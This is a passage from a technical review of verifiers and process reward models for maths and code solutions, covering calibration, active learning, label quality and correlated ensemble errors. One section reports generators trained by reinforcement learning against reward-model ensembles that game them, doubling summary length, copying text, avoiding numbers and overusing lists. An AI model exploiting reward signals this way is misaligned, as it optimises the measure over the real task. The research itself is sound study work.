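One safeguard is to have the expert check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts whenever the generator changes. In a sample of 100, the expert should find about 5 errors with the familiar generator and about 15 with the new one. That difference is large enough to notice, and the sample requires a third as many checks as the 300 disputed cases.

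In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to compare pairs of responses, and tested sending a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, when the reward model's uncertainty passed a threshold. This uncertainty depends on how far the pair lies from the training data, so estimating it takes one model instead of an ensemble. They did not send a pair merely because the reward model rated the two responses nearly equal, since a stronger judge may not help much with an ambiguous comparison.

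On RM-Bench, which tests the ability to detect subtle differences in content despite misleading differences in style, the reward model alone ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-R1 ranked 88.1% correctly. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised overall accuracy to 81.9%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so the run took 15% longer than with random pairs.

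Part of this gain may come from recognising a pair's subject rather than identifying individual hard pairs. The reward model was weakest on mathematics (59.5%) and code (54.2%), where DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.7% and 87.8%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 every pair in those two subjects would probably take more calls, but it would give an average of about 85%, which makes random routing a rather easy baseline to beat.

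### Setting the threshold

A developer also has to decide how much doubt should make a judge withhold its verdict. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose this threshold so that the verdicts the judge does give will agree with people at a set rate. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step on a few hundred labelled cases. At each step, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and they stop before that limit exceeds the error rate they allow.

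Suppose 200 cases pass some threshold and the judge is wrong on 20 of them. The observed error rate is 10%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%. A developer who can tolerate 15% errors can use this threshold, but one who can tolerate only 10% can't.

Jung and colleagues estimate a judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities. Disagreement between the runs lowers the average. With GPT-4 as the judge on one benchmark, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to under 10. The system sends a case to a stronger judge when a cheap one's confidence is too low, and withholds a verdict if even the strongest judge's confidence is too low.

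They tested the method on real chatbot conversations, aiming for 85% agreement with human preferences. It gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. When GPT-4 was used with the loosest threshold that reached 85% agreement on the labelled cases, without a confidence limit, it met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

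Jung and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a change of generator. They divided the chatbots into two separate groups, set the thresholds on one group's responses and applied them to the other's. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. This is encouraging, but it tests only whether the thresholds carry over. The judges were general-purpose models that had not been trained on solutions from either group, so they could not have learned shortcuts from them. A random division also tends to put similar chatbots in both groups.

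Some of the withheld cases were ambiguous. When the researchers collected several human opinions on each case, an average of 81.5% of people agreed with the majority on withheld cases, compared with 90.2% on the rest. In the invented example above, the expert settles every disputed solution correctly, but with real disputes, the expert would spend some time on cases with no clear answer. Such cases should be less common in mathematics than in chat, though the ProcessBench annotators also failed to agree on many solutions.

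### Whether disagreement rises on new generators

Xu and colleagues found that their reward model was more uncertain on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training set, and less accurate where it was more uncertain. A developer would want this pattern, but the prompts changed along with the responses, so the higher uncertainty can't be attributed to new generators alone. The uncertainty was also based on distance from the training data, which is a different measure from disagreement.

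There is a specific reason why disagreement can miss a change of generator when PRMs learn from rollouts. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance that the model used for the training rollouts succeeds from a given step, and q₂ is the chance for the generator now in use. Suppose a strong model produced the rollouts and succeeds from some step 80% of the time, while the weak generator now in use succeeds 30% of the time. Verifiers trained on the strong model's rollouts may all give the step about 0.8. They agree because they learned their labels well, so the first part of the error is near zero. The second part is 0.5, and adding more verifiers trained on the same rollouts won't reveal it.

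This argument doesn't apply directly to verifiers trained on whether a step is valid, because validity doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution. Those verifiers can still all agree on a wrong verdict if they share a blind spot.

Qiao and colleagues found the predicted overestimation when they tested a PRM for problems with images on a weaker generator, InternVL2.5-2B. Their remedy uses several scoring heads on one model. Each head has a fixed, randomly initialised network added to its output, to keep the heads from becoming identical. A small network then learns how much to trust each head on a given step, and a final adjustment moves weight towards the heads with lower scores:

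new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−score/β)

If three equally trusted heads give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and β is 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.70 to about 0.65. If all three give 0.8, the score stays at 0.8 whatever the weights. The adjustment therefore changes the score only when the heads disagree, and it does not correct the unanimous overestimate in the example above.

In best-of-16 on four benchmarks, this method averaged 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary PRM. Without the adjustment towards lower scores, it averaged 55.7%. Those tests used a single generator, InternVL3-8B, so they don't show whether the method narrows the generator gap.

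Under some conditions, two ordinary classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong, so a developer can estimate their error rate without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports one set of results in which image classifiers trained on different data disagreed on 70% of test images and were wrong on 68%. Classifiers that differed only in their random starting values were also wrong on 68% but disagreed on only 59%. This supports building an ensemble from verifiers trained on different solutions, since changing only the starting values may leave disagreement too low to reflect the error rate.

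How closely disagreement matches error depends on calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, and worse again on unfamiliar images. Checking calibration requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure error directly. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) finds that earlier methods of predicting error without labels are least reliable when the data have changed most. This is the situation when a verifier checks output from a generator in another family.

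### Recalibrating for each generator

The same problem affects a developer who uses one verifier and withholds verdicts when its score is low. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared PRM scores with the generator's chance of correctly finishing a partial solution, estimated from rollouts. The table gives the calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in percentage points. This is the difference between the average score and the actual success rate in each group of similar scores, averaged across groups. The AIME problems come from the 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions and are much harder on average than those in MATH500.

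| Generator | MATH500 solved in one attempt (%) | MATH500 error, before | MATH500 error, after recalibration | AIME error, before | AIME error, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
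| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. On MATH500, they were largest for the two ordinary Llama models. This could be because the PRM was trained on Qwen solutions, or because these models are the weakest generators. A generator's strength seems to matter more than its family on MATH500, since the PRM's error is slightly smaller for R1-Distill-Llama-8B than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solves about as many problems. On AIME, the errors were largest for the two R1 models, which write long exploratory solutions, so style may matter there.

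Park and colleagues recalibrated the PRM by collecting rollouts on 500 training problems and replacing its output layer with one that predicts a range for the success rate. The bottom of the range gives a cautious estimate, which a developer could use to decide when the model should answer "I don't know". The calibration error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is only 0.4 points, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems. A PRM that scored every solution zero would also have almost no calibration error, yet it would be useless for choosing between solutions.

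They tested the new scores by using them to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

This gives 2 attempts when p is 0.9 and 21 when p is 0.2, so an overconfident PRM makes sampling stop far too early. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the original scores led to about one attempt per problem and an accuracy of 22.8%. The recalibrated scores used 64% of the 64-attempt budget and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from using all of it. Recalibrating for a generator with different success rates requires new rollouts on problems with known answers.

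### Buying labels only for uncertain solutions

The other use of disagreement is active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to a PRM called ActPRM, which has many scoring heads on one shared model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The heads start from different random values, and the training loss penalises each head for moving far from its starting point, which helps keep them different.

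For every batch of unlabelled solutions, the heads score each step, and ActPRM calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. It counts a step as uncertain if

max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005.

The first condition flags steps whose average verdict is indecisive, and the second flags steps on which the heads disagree. A step with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.002 counts as certain. It becomes uncertain if the standard deviation rises to 0.01, or if the mean falls to 0.80 while the heads still agree. A standard deviation threshold as low as 0.005 shows how closely heads on a shared model tend to agree.

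ActPRM checks the steps of a solution for uncertainty, up to and including the first step it predicts to be wrong. If any of these steps is uncertain, a larger model, QwQ-32B, labels the solution. ActPRM then trains only on the labelled solutions in the batch. The choice of solutions therefore changes as the PRM improves.

Duan and colleagues tested this on solutions to 100,000 problems. ActPRM reached an average F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench with half the labels, the same as training with all of them. Choosing solutions at random scored 3.3 points lower with the same number of labels. With 62.5% of the labels, ActPRM reached 0.680.

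Using both conditions worked better than using either one alone. In a separate test with only the disagreement condition, performance improved with more heads, up to about 32. The extra heads seem to help by choosing what to label rather than by improving verdicts. A multi-head PRM trained on PRM800K without active learning scored 56.0, compared with 56.5 for a similar single-head PRM.

The savings may be somewhat smaller in practice, because Duan and colleagues chose the best of 12 threshold pairs using ProcessBench, the benchmark on which they report the result. Most of the other pairs also beat random selection, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice. The savings may also be smaller because the random baseline was the full training run stopped partway, which may do a little worse than a run planned to end there.

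They then applied ActPRM to 1,061,763 new solutions and labelled 563,030 of them, or 53%. Further training on these raised its ProcessBench score to 75.0, above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and by their estimate used far fewer labelling tokens. In a separate comparison, 256,000 of the chosen solutions gave consistently better results than the same number drawn from the whole pool.

All the solutions in these experiments came from two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues do not report separate ProcessBench scores for Qwen and Llama solutions. Their results show that active learning can reduce the number of labels needed, but they do not show that it helps a verifier judge solutions from held-out generators.

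### Why an earlier attempt found no benefit

Gleave and Irving had tried a similar idea on human preferences between summaries and found no significant benefit. They trained ensembles of reward models from one 417-million-parameter language model, giving each member a new final layer and a different random half of the data. They considered 16 pairs of summaries at a time and requested a label for the most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the pair on which the members disagreed most, the pair with the least confident prediction, and a pair containing a summary that one randomly chosen member scored highly. None of these clearly beat random choice over five training runs.

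To find out why, they needed the right probability for each pair, not just one person's preference. They trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from them. The correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

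Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same language model. That may be part of the explanation, but similar members don't make active learning impossible. ActPRM uses it with heads that have even more in common, since they share the whole model up to the final layer, whereas Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every layer of each member separately.

The difference in labels seems more important. People often disagree about which summary is better, and Gleave and Irving note that this randomness can drown out the useful signal. Selecting the pairs the model is least confident about therefore tends to pick ambiguous ones, which teach it little. A step in a mathematical solution is usually either valid or not, so a PRM's uncertainty more often reflects something it can learn.

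ActPRM also has an easier selection problem, because it only has to identify the least useful half of its solutions. Many of those are presumably routine work that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model can judge with confidence. Gleave and Irving's method had to find the best pair out of 16, using small reward models that agreed with people only about 62% of the time even after training on the full dataset. A weak correlation between disagreement and error may be enough to discard easy cases but not to identify the best ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

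When solutions come from many generators, active learning has the same weakness as withholding verdicts. In the 1,000-solution example, all 105 wrong verdicts on the new generator are unanimous. If the scores are also decisive, ActPRM's rule would skip all of those solutions, although training on them would help the verifiers most. Spending part of the annotation budget on randomly chosen solutions from each generator would catch some of them.

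## Better labels and stronger verifiers as the alternative

Lean, the program that checks formal proofs, gives a proof the same result whoever wrote it, because it tests every step against fixed rules. A verifier of ordinary solutions can't be that strict, but the more of the reasoning it checks, the less the author should matter. On this view, the generator gap comes mostly from poor labels and weak verifiers. If label errors depend on the generator, the verifier learns about the generator as well as the mathematics. If the verifier is too weak to check a step, it has to rely on length, layout and tone. Pooling generators, altering solutions and combining verifiers make that reliance less harmful, but accurate labels and a more capable verifier would make most of it unnecessary.

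### Rollout, judge and human labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of step labels for PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For rollout labels, a model wrote eight continuations from each step of 860,000 solutions, and a step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. For judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the same solutions and looked for the first error in each. The human labels came from PRM800K. The researchers also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of rollout labels.

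The table gives F1 on ProcessBench. The last column is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when each PRM chose among eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
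| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRMs trained on 860,000 solutions differ only in their labels. Judge labels raised average F1 by 6.4 points over rollout labels. Judge labels did worse on the grade-school problems but about twice as well on the two hardest subsets.

Rollouts can mislabel steps on hard problems because the model may rarely reach the right answer even from a valid step. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the valid step is labeled incorrect. At a 50% success rate, this happens only 0.4% of the time. A PRM trained on such labels learns to reject correct work on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM with rollout labels accepted 41.3% of correct solutions, while the one with judge labels accepted 97.1%. Both missed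 most errors there, locating 12.7% and 24.7% of them respectively.

The result for human labels is the best argument for prioritizing labels. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and its solutions come from GPT-4 alone. It has less than a third as many solutions as the 860,000 used to train two other PRMs, yet the PRM trained on it scored highest on every ProcessBench subset except GSM8K. That PRM had seen none of the Qwen and Llama models that wrote the test solutions, while the other two had learned from Qwen models. Accurate labels seem to have mattered more here than familiar generators, although ProcessBench makes the division into steps more uniform, which makes unfamiliar solutions easier to judge. GPT-4's solutions may also have been better training material for reasons unrelated to the labels.

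Human labels are expensive, and *R-PRM* (2025) describes the limited quality and quantity of step-level data as an unsolved problem.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues combined the two cheaper kinds of label, from rollouts and from a judge, by keeping a solution only when both placed the first error at the same step. Suppose one of eight continuations from the $8 step in Tim's flawed solution corrects the price and reaches $34. That step then counts as correct under the rollout labels, but a careful judge marks it as wrong. Because the labels disagree, the method leaves the solution out of the training set.

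The two methods agreed on about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on those scored about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels. Filtering therefore saved training compute but not annotation, because every solution still needed both rollouts and a judge label. It probably also removed more hard problems than easy ones, because both methods make more mistakes on hard problems.

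Hard rollout labels and soft ones (the share of continuations that succeed) gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. Requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct made the PRM worse. This makes sense if the aim is to judge validity, because a soft label of 0.25 on a valid step mainly reflects the weakness of the model that wrote the continuations.

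### How much of the final score comes from labels

The team's released PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, uses consensus filtering and scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. Duan and colleagues list it alongside the PRM that scored 28.9 with rollout labels, and say both used 860,000 solutions. If that were right, better labels would account for a gain of almost 45 points.

Zhang and colleagues' account doesn't support this. The two PRMs share a base model, but the one that scored 28.9 was trained on the 440,000 Math-Shepherd solutions. The data pool for the released PRM covered about 500,000 problems, each with six to eight solutions generated by Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The problems, the generators and the amount of data therefore differed, as well as the labels.

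A closer comparison is a PRM trained on unfiltered rollout labels from a pool built in the same way, which scored 40.2. The difference is 33 points, and filtering is the main known cause. However, the paper doesn't confirm that the two pools contained the same solutions, or explain why filtering the 860,000 solutions helped so much less. Quantity may be one reason, since filtering 3 million solutions in another experiment left 1.5 million, over four times as many as survived from the smaller pool. The controlled comparison supports a gain of about 6 points from better labels, and the gain for the released PRM is probably a good deal higher.

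Varying the generators seems to have made little difference to these scores, though the PRMs also differ in other ways. With rollout labels, the PRM trained on a mix of Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math solutions scored 40.2, and the one trained on the 860,000 solutions from Qwen2-Math alone scored 40.1. Among PRMs with judge labels, AURORA, which used five generators, scored 74.3, and ActPRM, which used two Qwen models, scored 75.0.

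### Why best-of-N reverses the order

In best-of-8, the PRM trained on rollout labels did best, followed by the one trained on judge labels and then the one trained on human labels. The first two were trained on 860,000 solutions, but only a point separated the three. None of the PRMs in the table matched majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Best-of-N counts these solutions as correct, so a PRM that rejects them loses accuracy. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. On average across its four subsets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 3.8% of them, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the released PRM in 53.9%.

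A generator gap could also produce this order. The candidates came from a Qwen model, which favours the PRMs trained on Qwen solutions over the one trained on GPT-4 solutions. The experiment used no candidates from another model family, so it can't rule this out.

Good labels also don't make up for a verifier that is too small. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points when choosing among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. When the 72-billion-parameter version generated the solutions, the same PRM scored 69.9%, slightly below majority voting's 70.2%. Both generators had supplied training solutions, so the drop is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the larger one's solutions. The team's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 70.7% on the larger generator's solutions.

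### Aletheia

Long reasoning can also make a verifier more capable. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9 with only a prompt, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 78.3 for the best PRM.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested whether long reasoning also helps when the generator changes. Their verifiers read a list of two to five programs for the same problem and pick the best one without running any of them. Exactly one program in each list passes all the tests. The same generator wrote every program in a list, so a verifier can't succeed by recognising the generator.

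The 50,000 training lists came from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The held-out generators were larger models from the same families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. In both cases the wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests, and none of the test problems appeared in training.

The researchers trained the verifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the right program. The long-reasoning verifiers could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering. The others wrote a short chain of reasoning of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives the percentage of lists in which the verifier chose the right program. Guessing would score 32.1%, and the retention figures are corrected for this.

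| Verifier | Reasoning | Training generators | Stronger generators | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | short | 38.8 | 40.5 | −1.7 | 126% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | long | 49.6 | 46.1 | 3.5 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | short | 57.7 | 51.8 | 5.9 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | long | 74.8 | 67.3 | 7.5 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | short | 63.5 | 55.1 | 8.3 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | long | 88.0 | 83.7 | 4.4 | 92% |
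| Olmo 3, 7B | short | 66.0 | 58.5 | 7.5 | 78% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | long | 86.2 | 74.1 | 12.1 | 78% |

Long reasoning improved every model's accuracy on the stronger generators, adding 28.5 points at 14 billion parameters. Even if the short-reasoning verifier had lost no accuracy when the generator changed, it would still have been 20 points behind the long-reasoning one. Making the verifier more capable would therefore have improved accuracy on new generators far more here than closing its generator gap.

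The evidence that long reasoning makes a verifier less sensitive to the generator is less clear. Retention rose from 73% to 92% at 14 billion parameters, but only from 77% to 82% at 7 billion, and it didn't change for Olmo 3. The smallest verifier's 126% retention means little, because its accuracy on the training generators was less than seven points above chance. Much of the improvement at 14 billion also depended on the token limit. With limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the long-reasoning verifiers retained 80% and 82%.

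The choice of measure also matters, because a relative increase in errors depends on the starting error rate. The 14-billion-parameter verifier with long reasoning made 36% more errors on the stronger generators, as its error rate rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. The short-reasoning verifier started with a higher error rate and made only 23% more errors.

Factors other than unfamiliarity may explain some of the decline. The lists from stronger generators cover 151 problems, and those from the training generators cover 456. A strong model rarely fails most of the tests on an easy problem, so its lists probably come from harder problems. The long-reasoning Qwen2.5 verifiers also started from versions already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the short-reasoning ones started from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Comparing the two groups includes the effect of that earlier training.

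Subtle errors lowered verifier accuracy more than new generators did. When the training generators' wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, the best verifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 66.8%, a drop of 21 points, compared with 4 points for the change of generator.

Another test altered the programs in ways that might mislead a verifier, for example by adding a claim that a wrong program was correct. The largest verifier, with the longest reasoning, remained fairly robust, while the smallest ones with short token limits did no better than guessing. Long reasoning alone was not enough, since at 7 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the long-reasoning verifier was less robust than the short-reasoning one.

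Venkatkrishna and colleagues also checked their results on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using 16 programs per problem generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Picking a program at random would solve 15.6% of the problems, and picking a correct one whenever there was one would solve 26.2%. The 14-billion-parameter verifier solved 24.8% with long reasoning and 18.6% with short reasoning. This supports the value of long reasoning on new problems, but it doesn't test a new generator, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was one of the four used in training.

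### The missing single-family test

*Aletheia* holds out larger models but not new families. A verifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B has probably learned some habits that Llama 3.1 70B shares. The experiments also include no verifier trained on only one family, so they can't show whether using four families helped.

In the closest test of a wider training mixture, Venkatkrishna and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and added lists from the stronger generators to its training data, along with lists containing subtle errors and altered programs, each making up a quarter of the total. On the stronger generators, three training methods that use less compute gained about a point or less. The short-reasoning verifier fell from 40.5% to 37.1%. The full method with long reasoning reached 41.5%, compared with 46.1% when it trained only on the weaker generators with the longest token limit.

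This is some evidence that adding the target generators isn't enough when the verifier is weak. But the extra lists replaced ordinary ones, and this small verifier was not far above chance to begin with. A 14-billion-parameter verifier might benefit more from the same variety.

### Showing the verifier similar problems

A developer can also help a verifier at test time without making it larger. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RetrievalPRM, which adds solved examples to the prompt to help the PRM judge unfamiliar problems and generators. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar questions in a database. The prompt includes some of these questions with their solutions. It also includes individual steps that resemble the one the PRM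 has to judge, taken only from solutions to similar questions. This restriction matters because the letter p might mean a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

Similar questions are meant to help with unfamiliar problems, and similar steps with unfamiliar ways of writing. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench with each part switched on or off.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
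|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Similar questions provide most of the gain. Adding similar steps to the prompt as well raises the average by only 0.8 points, nearly all of it on Omni-MATH. If unfamiliar writing were the main difficulty, the steps would probably help more. However, the retrieved questions come with full solutions, so they also show the PRM other ways of writing a step.

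The largest gain from the questions, 9 points, is on GSM8K, whose problems were already in the training data, so the questions probably don't help mainly by making unfamiliar problems more familiar. A simpler explanation is that a worked solution to a similar problem makes any solution easier to check. The scores average over all twelve ProcessBench generators, so they don't show whether the examples narrow the generator gap.

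### The case for still pooling generators

Supporters of pooling can reply that much of this evidence comes from verifiers that already had mixed training data, which may explain some of their robustness. *Aletheia* used four model families, the released Qwen PRM used models of two generations and two sizes, and RetrievalPRM was trained on both PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The main exception is the PRM trained only on PRM800K, which did well for its size. But these studies did not include a matching PRM trained on human-labelled solutions from several generators, which might have done better still.

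ProcessBench may also understate the value of pooling. AURORA's PRM led the released Qwen PRM by much more on UniversalBench, which includes long exploratory solutions, than on ProcessBench. Despite the doubts about that comparison, it suggests variety matters more for such solutions.

Even when every label is right, a shortcut such as the length of a solution may predict correctness. A more capable verifier can check the steps instead, but training still rewards it for using length. Long reasoning makes the verifier less likely to rely on length but doesn't rule it out. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer, so a verifier could write out a plausible check and style could still influence its verdict.

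The accuracy of the labels can depend on the generator. The judge in the Qwen team's filter was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught a much smaller share of a strong generator's wrong solutions than of a weak one's. When the judge misses an error, the filter discards the solution if the rollouts detect the error and keeps it with a wrong label if they don't. The verifier therefore trains on fewer correctly labeled examples of strong generators' subtle mistakes, and adding more of their solutions won't help much until a better judge labels them.

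## Whether verifiers in an ensemble make the same mistakes

When every verifier in an ensemble makes the same mistake, voting can't correct it and there is no disagreement to reveal it. The ensemble's value therefore depends on how often its verifiers make the same mistakes, especially on solutions from generators they weren't trained on.

### What correlation costs an average

Suppose M verifiers each give a solution the ideal score plus some error. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two verifiers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has M terms of σ², one per verifier, and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Averaging divides the sum by M and its variance by M², so

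variance of the average = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

The table gives the share of a single verifier's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation ρ | 5 verifiers | 20 verifiers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

If verifiers' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five verifiers reduces the error variance to 68% of a single verifier's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 60%. The five reduce variance about as much as 1.5 independent verifiers would (1/0.68).

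The formula leaves out any average error that the verifiers share. If they all overrate a new generator's solutions by 0.2, their mean score is also 0.2 too high. This can change which solutions pass a fixed acceptance threshold, but not how they rank in best-of-N.

### The ceiling on a vote

If every verifier in an ensemble misjudges the same tenth of solutions, no rule that returns one of their verdicts can be more than 90% accurate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this limit.

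For example, suppose three verifiers judge 100 solutions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10, which gives a correlation of 0.375. In one case, all three are wrong on the same 10 solutions, and each makes 10 further mistakes alone. The ceiling is 90%, and a majority vote reaches it. In the other case, each pair shares a different 10 mistakes, so all three are never wrong together and the ceiling is 100%. But two of the three are wrong on each of 30 solutions, so a majority vote is only 70% accurate, while each verifier alone is 80% accurate. A developer with labelled solutions would do better to count how often the majority is wrong, and how often all the verifiers are, than to measure pairwise correlation.

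Chen counted shared failures among 67 models, though the models were solving problems rather than verifying solutions. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 MATH500 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result noticeably.

The share of questions that every verifier gets wrong could be lower than the share that every answering model gets wrong, because a verifier has only two possible verdicts and will sometimes be right by luck. On 79 questions from GPQA Diamond, every model failed the same 10 when Chen removed the answer options, but with the options, at least one model answered each question correctly.

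### Different pretraining, same flaws

When the members of an ensemble differ only in their fine-tuning seed, they share everything the base model learned in pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether varying the pretraining works better. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

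The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on general assistant responses.

In best-of-N on summaries, a five-member ensemble with varied pretraining picked summaries that beat the generator's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it may share some of the ensembles' errors because it was trained on the same preferences. With PaLM 2 as a separate judge, varied pretraining also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task.

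Eisenstein and colleagues then trained generators against the ensembles with reinforcement learning and found five flaws that even varied pretraining did not prevent. The summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A generator rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. The assistant began to format roughly half of its answers as lists.

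The reward models in the ensemble favoured lists, although nothing obvious in the preference labels would have trained them to. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. This is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to fix shared errors by balancing the training data, because lists were already balanced.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. In their experiments, the reward models' rankings agreed less as the generator moved away from its starting point, particularly between models with different pretraining. A developer would want this increase in disagreement, but the ensemble still rewarded the five flaws.

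### How shared errors grow with accuracy

The T5 models had the same architecture and drew their pretraining text from the same source, but errors also overlap in more varied groups that include models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the rates were 42% and 13%.

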